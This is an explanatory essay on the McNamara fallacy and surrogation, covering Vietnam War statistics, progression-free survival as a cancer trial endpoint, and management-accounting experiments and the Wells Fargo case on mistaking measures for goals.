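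McNamara did eventually try to measure the x-factor. In 1966 he asked the CIA for a way to track the government's standing in the countryside, which led to the Hamlet Evaluation System. Every month American advisers graded thousands of hamlets from A to E on security and development. Many advisers spoke little Vietnamese and had more hamlets than they could visit properly, so their precise-looking grades were often guesses. This fits the other half of Yankelovich's second step, giving an arbitrary number to what can't easily be measured.

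The evidence that fits the usual story least well comes from the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, where McNamara's civilian analysts worked. In May 1967 its head, Alain Enthoven, told McNamara that the enemy fired first in more than 90 percent of company-sized firefights. Since the enemy mostly chose when to fight, it could also control how many men it lost. Enthoven thought it could hold its losses to about 2,000 a week, or about 104,000 a year, however many troops the United States sent. By a common American estimate, some 200,000 young men reached military age each year in North Vietnam alone, so on these figures attrition could not succeed.

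McNamara had already reached a similar view. In a memo to President Lyndon Johnson in October 1966, he put enemy losses at more than 60,000 a year, but judged that the enemy could more than replace them and saw no sign that its morale was breaking. He saw no reasonable way to end the war soon. In 1967 he argued against large reinforcements and for limiting the bombing. He kept most of these doubts from the public and left office in February 1968.

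Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith argued in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that the war had suffered from too little analysis rather than too much. They were defending their own office, but the 1967 calculation supports their argument. In *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of the book for Time, Barrett objected that such analysis came only after the government had committed itself to the crucial policy. Barrett also thought the book failed to explain why McNamara had not applied his own techniques to the war, and wondered whether McNamara was "too human to resist the political inertia around him".

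In the attrition strategy, then, bad counting did more damage than too much counting. The Army tracked enemy deaths closely, if unreliably, and gave too little weight to replacements. When analysts compared deaths with replacements, they found that the strategy was failing. But nobody could tell from the numbers why so many Vietnamese kept fighting, and McNamara eventually agreed with his critics on this. The economist John Kay quotes McNamara's memoir *In Retrospect*, which blames American misjudgments on "our profound ignorance of the history, culture and politics" of the people involved.

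### Tumor growth and survival

Doctors have since warned of the fallacy in cancer research. A trial of a new drug needs a primary endpoint, the main result by which the drug is judged. One such endpoint is overall survival, the time from a patient's random assignment to a treatment until death from any cause. Another is progression-free survival, which is measured from the same starting point until the cancer measurably grows or spreads or the patient dies, whichever comes first. In 2012 the oncologists Christopher Booth and Elizabeth Eisenhauer invoked the McNamara fallacy in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, asking whether progression-free survival was "meaningful or simply measurable". A drug can delay growth on a scan without helping patients live longer or feel better.

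Researchers like progression-free survival (PFS) as an endpoint because it gives faster answers from smaller trials. HemOnc Today's *Quest for clinically meaningful PFS benefit an ‘imperfect science’* (2014) connects this with tight research budgets. *Letter to Editor JCO* (2012), a reply to Booth and Eisenhauer, gives the example of a drug that extends the median time before progression from 3 months to 6, after which patients in both groups live for another year. Median survival is 15 months without the drug and 18 with it. The gain is 3 months on both measures, but the drug roughly halves the rate of progression while cutting the rate of death by only about 17 percent, which is much harder to distinguish from chance.

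Under the standard formula for trial size, a trial with two equal groups that uses progression-free survival needs about 65 progressions or deaths for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. A trial that uses overall survival needs about 945 deaths. If trials had to use overall survival, they could therefore miss a drug that gives patients three more months.

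Booth and other colleagues returned to the subject in late 2023, arguing that regulators should not approve cancer drugs on progression-free survival as the primary endpoint. Targeted Therapies in Oncology's *Should Progression-Free Survival Be the Primary End Point* (2024) describes one problem they raised. If side effects drive 20 percent of patients to quit a new drug before their first scan, the analysis records no progression for them, so the result rests on the 80 percent who could tolerate the drug and makes it look better than it is.

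In August 2025 the US drug regulator, the FDA, published *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials*, which recommends overall survival as the primary endpoint "when feasible". The guidance still accepts progression-free survival where patients live so long that waiting for deaths would be impractical, but it recommends that every randomized trial check survival for signs of harm. One reason was that a whole class of blood-cancer drugs had delayed progression impressively and later turned out to have detriments, according to Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official (Targeted Oncology, 2025). The guidance is not binding, and FDA's *Guidance Documents Regarding Oncology and Hematologic Malignancies*, a list with entries up to January 2026, still shows it as a draft.

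The McNamara label fits this dispute only partly. The FDA says researchers can measure overall survival "easily and precisely", so the dispute is mostly about whether to use a measure that gives results sooner or one that takes longer. Quality of life is closer to what Yankelovich had in mind, since it is harder to measure and easier to leave out.

### The case for counting anyway

*Robert McNamara quote that pertains to benchmarks, their limitations and contributions*, a post on a blog about managing legal departments, quotes McNamara's answer to critics of his methods. He told a college audience that the existence of things beyond precise measurement "is no excuse for neglecting the arduous task" of analyzing what people can measure. Yankelovich concedes this in his first step. Fischer called the opposite mistake the "antinomian fallacy", the belief that "facts which count best, count least".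 He accused several eminent historians of it, including one who had called quantification a "Bitch-Goddess".

Judgment without measurement also has a poor record. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or statistical rule. On average the rules were about 10 percent more accurate. They clearly beat the experts in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts clearly won in at most 16 percent. FitzGerald's hunch about Vietnam was right, but Westmoreland also trusted his judgment when he told Americans in November 1967 that the end was coming into view. Two months later the enemy attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive.

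These studies cover only questions with a clear outcome, such as whether a patient relapsed, so researchers could check both kinds of prediction. Officials in Vietnam had no such check on villagers' loyalties during the war. But they could have treated a hunch like FitzGerald's as a reason to test the statistics, for instance by comparing the body count with the number of weapons captured, or enemy losses with the number of enemy recruits.

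## Surrogation: when managers mistake the measure for the goal

Surrogation means losing sight of the difference between a measure and what it represents. People who forget this difference are unlikely to test a statistic like the body count. The accounting researchers Choi, Hecht and Tayler introduced the term in *Lost in Translation* (2012) to describe managers who don't fully appreciate that measures only represent a company's aims, and who act "as though the measures were the construct of interest". A construct is the abstract thing a measure stands for, such as customer satisfaction.

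Suppose a company wants satisfied customers, so it surveys them. At first the manager in charge treats an average score of 8.2 out of 10 as a clue to how customers feel. After a year of reporting and defending the score in meetings, the manager thinks of it as customer satisfaction itself. If a colleague then proposes fixing the company's confusing bills, which the survey doesn't ask about, the manager sees no point because the score would stay the same.

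The word comes from the accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri. Ijiri's 1975 book on accounting measurement, as quoted in Akinyele's *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (2019), defines a surrogate as anything people use to convey information about the state of something else. Figures, Ijiri wrote, "have no utility in themselves apart from their function to represent". Every sales figure and thermometer reading is a surrogate in this sense, and there is nothing wrong with using one. Surrogation is the mistake of forgetting that the figure only represents something else.

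Gaming, by contrast, is deliberate. Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!*, a magazine article on performance measures, gives the example of an IT help desk that judges technicians by how many requests they close per shift. A technician who picks the easy requests to look good, knowing that the hard ones are piling up, is gaming the measure, while one who picks them because they believe closing many requests is good service has surrogated. The two would look the same to a supervisor, but dropping the measure from performance reviews should change only how the first technician behaves.

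Researchers don't always separate surrogation from gaming. Akinyele writes that managers may surrogate "consciously or subconsciously", but consciously choosing to chase the measure is hard to distinguish from gaming. In an interview with Schmitt (2025) for *Why measures often hijack strategic objectives*, Paul Black of Auburn University illustrates the harm of surrogation with managers who send surveys only to happy customers. These managers presumably know that they are leaving out unhappy customers, so the example may describe gaming instead.

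### Answering an easier question

Choi and colleagues explained surrogation through attribute substitution, an idea the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick set out in 2002. People facing a hard question sometimes answer an easier one without noticing. For example, someone judging how dangerous a city is may go by how easily they can recall a crime there.

Surrogation happens under three conditions, all common in offices. The goal must be hard to picture, as the feelings of thousands of customers are. An easier substitute must be available, such as a score on a screen. And the manager must fail to notice and reject the substitution. A company makes the substitution more tempting when it tells managers that the score represents customer satisfaction, which is partly true.

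If this explanation is right, how a company pays its managers should affect how they think as well as what they want. A bonus that depends on one measure keeps managers thinking about that measure. When the bonus depends on several measures of the same goal, no single measure is an obvious replacement for the goal. Choi and colleagues therefore predicted more surrogation with one measure than with several, and their two experiments supported the prediction.

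### Ruling out simple money-seeking

That result alone would not show that anybody was confused, because people whose pay depends on a survey score have a good reason to favor it even if they understand its flaws. But the researchers found that people still favored the measure after the incentive was removed, and even when favoring it cost them money.

A made-up example shows why the second test is more convincing. Project A would raise a survey score by 10 points and real satisfaction by 2, while project B would raise the score by 4 and satisfaction by 6. A manager who earns $1 per point of survey score makes $10 from A and $4 from B, so they could choose A either out of greed or because they mistake the score for satisfaction. If the company instead pays $1 per point of real satisfaction, A earns the manager $2 and B earns $6. A manager who still chooses A gives up $4, so greed can't be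 the reason, though habit might be.

Akinyele's own experiment lacks this safeguard. In it, 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, imagined running a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways of cutting costs, all of which kept the water within the acceptable range but could lower its quality. Half received fixed pay of $5 on top of a participation fee, and the others received a bonus, in an experimental currency, equal to 20 percent of the plant's savings. On a scale where higher numbers meant more surrogation, the bonus group averaged 6.98 and the fixed-pay group 4.56. The gap is about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

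Akinyele interprets this as surrogation, but participants who understood what they were doing to the water would also have earned more by choosing the bigger savings. The experiment also described the city council as either rigid or flexible about cost cutting. This made no significant difference, possibly because participants focused more on their own pay than on an imaginary council.

### Chess players and their bosses

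*Let Me Explain!* describes a 2019 experiment in which Jeremiah Bentley tested whether gaming a measure can lead people to believe in it. He recruited experienced chess players because chess has both a crude measure of who is winning and a good one. The crude measure, material count, adds up the pieces each side has left. The good one, a chess program's score, also accounts for where the pieces stand.

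The players acting as employees looked at ten chessboards in each of three phases, saw the material count for each board, and bet on whether white or black would win. In the first phase they bet for themselves. In the second they bet for a boss, who divided a bonus among four employees after seeing their bets and the material counts, but not the boards. In the third they bet for themselves again.

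Some boards gave one side an advantage in pieces, and others an equally large advantage in position. In one pair, the program scored the two boards at 4.34 and 4.36, but the material counts were 4 and 0. An experienced player should bet about the same amount on each. Bentley measured bias as the average bet on boards with a material advantage minus the average bet on boards with a positional advantage.

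All the employees wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but only half of them knew that the boss would read the explanations. Among those who didn't know, bias rose when the boss was judging them. This was sensible, because a bet on the side with fewer pieces would look foolish to someone who couldn't see the board. But when these employees went back to betting for themselves, their bias did not return to its original level, even though impressing the boss no longer earned them anything.

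The players whose boss read their explanations bet much as they had before, during the second phase and after it. Since everyone wrote explanations, writing alone can't account for the difference. Knowing that the boss would read a good reason for an odd-looking bet seems to have helped.

Bentley's explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. A player who keeps betting on material to please the boss can relieve the discomfort by deciding that material really does matter that much. In Bentley's analysis, the distorted bets partly explained the change in beliefs, and the effect was larger among people who strongly preferred to be consistent. Such people might also repeat their earlier bets just to be consistent, so the later bets are imperfect evidence of what they believed. Still, it is striking that the bias lasted, because the players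 knew chess well and were now betting for themselves. If Bentley is right, gaming a measure can lead an employee to surrogate.

### Surrogation without a bonus

Surrogation can occur without incentive pay. In *Surrogation Fundamentals* (2022), Black, Tayler and two colleagues found that people began to surrogate on a measure simply because they had received it, even when the researchers told them it counted the same as other measures toward their pay. A company that stops paying bonuses for a survey score but keeps showing it to managers every week may solve only part of the problem.

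The same four researchers then worked with the neuroscientist Brock Kirwan on *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (2024). Volunteers with some knowledge of accounting and business read concrete words, abstract words, measures and strategic objectives while functional MRI tracked changes in blood flow, a sign of brain activity. Brain regions that were more active for concrete words than for abstract ones were also more active for measures than for objectives. People who showed more brain activity and took longer to answer also surrogated less.

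These results fit attribute substitution, which requires the measure to come to mind more easily than the goal. They don't show that people substitute the measure for the goal because measures are concrete. The link between slower answers and less surrogation is only a correlation. Extra thought may prevent surrogation, but people who already understand the difference between a measure and a goal may also answer more slowly because they have more to think about. Black told Schmitt that the team "looked at the neuroscience behind why it happens", but the scans can't establish why it happens.

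### Choosing the strategy

If managers surrogate because the goal is hard to bring to mind, getting them to think about the goal should help. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, tested two ways of involving people in a company's strategy. Choosing the strategy reduced surrogation, but deliberating about it without making the choice had no detectable effect, which surprised the researchers.

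The simplest version of their theory doesn't easily explain this result, because deliberation should also make a goal easier to remember. Perhaps choosing a strategy makes people feel responsible for it. The researchers concluded that involvement in the choice appeared to be "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for reducing surrogation. Involvement can't be necessary in general, since Bentley's players avoided surrogation without choosing any strategy. Letting every branch manager choose the strategy would also be impractical in most companies.

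Asking for explanations is easier, but the kind of explanation may matter. *Performance evaluation criteria and information processing in complex decision making* (He, Kuang and colleagues, early 2026) reports two experiments on a closely related mistake. Participants assessed a subsidiary and knew that an evaluator would judge their written justification. Some had to justify their process, and others had to explain how their answer served the organization's objectives.

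In the first experiment, the researchers presented the same financial results in either large numbers with small units or small numbers with large units, such as 5,000 thousand or 5 million. People who had to justify their process predicted higher profits when the numbers looked bigger. Those who had to justify their answer by the organization's objectives showed no significant difference. In the second experiment, the subsidiary's net income was the same for everyone but came mainly from either lasting or temporary sources. Participants thinking about objectives rated the subsidiary's prospects higher when its income came from lasting sources, while those thinking about process distinguished less between the two.

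The researchers call the second mistake earnings fixation. It resembles surrogation because people relied on one prominent number to judge something broader, but the experiment did not test whether they had come to see net income and future prospects as the same thing. The study suggests that a company could try Bentley's remedy by asking employees how a decision helps customers rather than whether they followed the right steps.

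Another possible remedy is a more flexible measurement system. In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), Kelly Wang, Mandy Cheng and Linda Chang tested this with an experiment on product innovation. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and when the investment decisions had opportunity costs, meaning that managers who chose one option gave up the benefits of another. A company in a stable market therefore has less reason to expect the same benefit.

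### Wells Fargo

The most famous business example of surrogation is the American bank Wells Fargo, which tried to sell each customer several products, a practice known as cross-selling. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties because employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. It had already fired about 5,300 people for such conduct, and later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorized.

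In a 2019 cover story for *Harvard Business Review*, Michael Harris and Tayler argued that the bank's managers had surrogated. The bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and the number of products per customer was a reasonable sign of one, since people tend to buy more from a bank they trust. But in Harris and Tayler's account, management inadvertently let the number replace the relationship as the goal. Opening an account that a customer never asked for raises the number but damages the relationship.

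Surrogation doesn't describe the employees who opened the accounts very well. Somebody who secretly opens an account in a customer's name can hardly believe that it shows the customer's trust. The bank's own investigation blamed a distorted sales culture and aggressive management, which together "created pressure on employees to sell unwanted or unneeded products", according to CUSO Magazine's *The Monster Lurking in Your Data* (2021). The investigation also found a 2004 internal memo projecting 680 cases of what it called sales gaming that year, up from 63 in 2000. The misconduct in the branches was therefore mostly gaming under pressure, and some of it was fraud.

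Surrogation is more plausible among the executives, who saw the cross-selling figures every quarter but rarely met the customers. But they had also received warnings. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused two former leaders, including the chief executive John Stumpf, of misleading investors about the figures. Stumpf settled without admitting or denying the findings. An executive who knew the figures were inflated and promoted them anyway was not surrogating.

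MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a reply to Harris and Tayler, objects that such accounts make top managers look like "innocent victims" of their own numbers, and compares this to "blaming speedometers for drunk driving". The objection is fair about responsibility, because executives choose the measures and the penalties for missing them. But it doesn't refute the diagnosis of surrogation, because a manager can make an honest mistake about what a number means and still be responsible for the result.

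### Surrogation on purpose

Most of this research treats surrogation as an accident that harms the company, but some executives seem to want it. In *Synthesizing enterprise data to strategically align performance*, Reinking, Arnold and Sutton (2020) describe an exploratory field study of 27 managers, from executives to middle management. They concluded that executives design dashboards, the screens that display a company's key figures, so that the managers below them will treat the measures as the strategy. This seemed to happen because those managers believed the measures matched the strategy and improved performance, and it depended on the quality of the dashboard and its information.

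A related paper, *Synthesizing Enterprise Data Through Digital Dashboards to Strategically Align Performance*, suggests that deliberate surrogation may benefit a company at its lower operational levels. This is plausible where the measure is good and the manager has little power to exploit its flaws. For example, a warehouse supervisor who focuses only on shipping every order on time may do more for customers than one who keeps reconsidering the company's strategy.

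The evidence for a benefit is weak, however, because it relies on managers' own views of how well they and their organizations were performing. Managers who have surrogated would judge performance by the dashboard, so they would think following it worked. It is also unclear how many managers had confused the measure with the goal. Some may have understood the difference and followed the dashboard because their bosses wanted them to.

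The field study's findings conflict less with the experiments than they seem to. Bentley's chess task deliberately included boards on which the measure was misleading, so relying on it was bound to cause errors, whereas the dashboards in the field study were supposed to match the strategy. Together, the studies suggest that surrogation does little harm while a measure closely tracks its goal, but makes it harder for people to notice when the two diverge.

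### From the laboratory to the office

Akinyele notes that most studies of surrogation have used laboratory experiments and calls for field research. An online worker who spends a few minutes imagining a water plant has no contact with its customers. Real managers hear from angry customers and colleagues in other departments, which might remind them that a good score is not the same as a good service. But they may also work with the same measure for years and have a promotion that depends on it, which could make surrogation worse than anything seen in the laboratory. The experiments can't show which influence is stronger.

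The participants may be less of a problem. More than half of the workers in Akinyele's sample had over ten years of work experience, although few would have run anything like a water plant. Bentley's chess players had expertise in the task they performed, so their bias is harder to dismiss as a beginner's mistake.

A small group of researchers also produced much of the evidence. Tayler's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists the 2012, 2013, 2022 and 2024 studies and the article on Wells Fargo. Bentley's experiment and the one on flexible measurement came from other researchers, so the idea doesn't depend entirely on one team. Bentley has since joined Tayler and others on an unpublished paper about surrogation, however.

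A company with many branches could run a more realistic test by ending bonuses for a survey score in a random half of them and rewarding something closer to the goal, such as how many customers stay. If managers in those branches still favored projects that raised the score over projects that kept customers, financial incentives could not easily explain it. Interviews could help establish whether the managers had confused the score with satisfaction or were just slow to change their habits.
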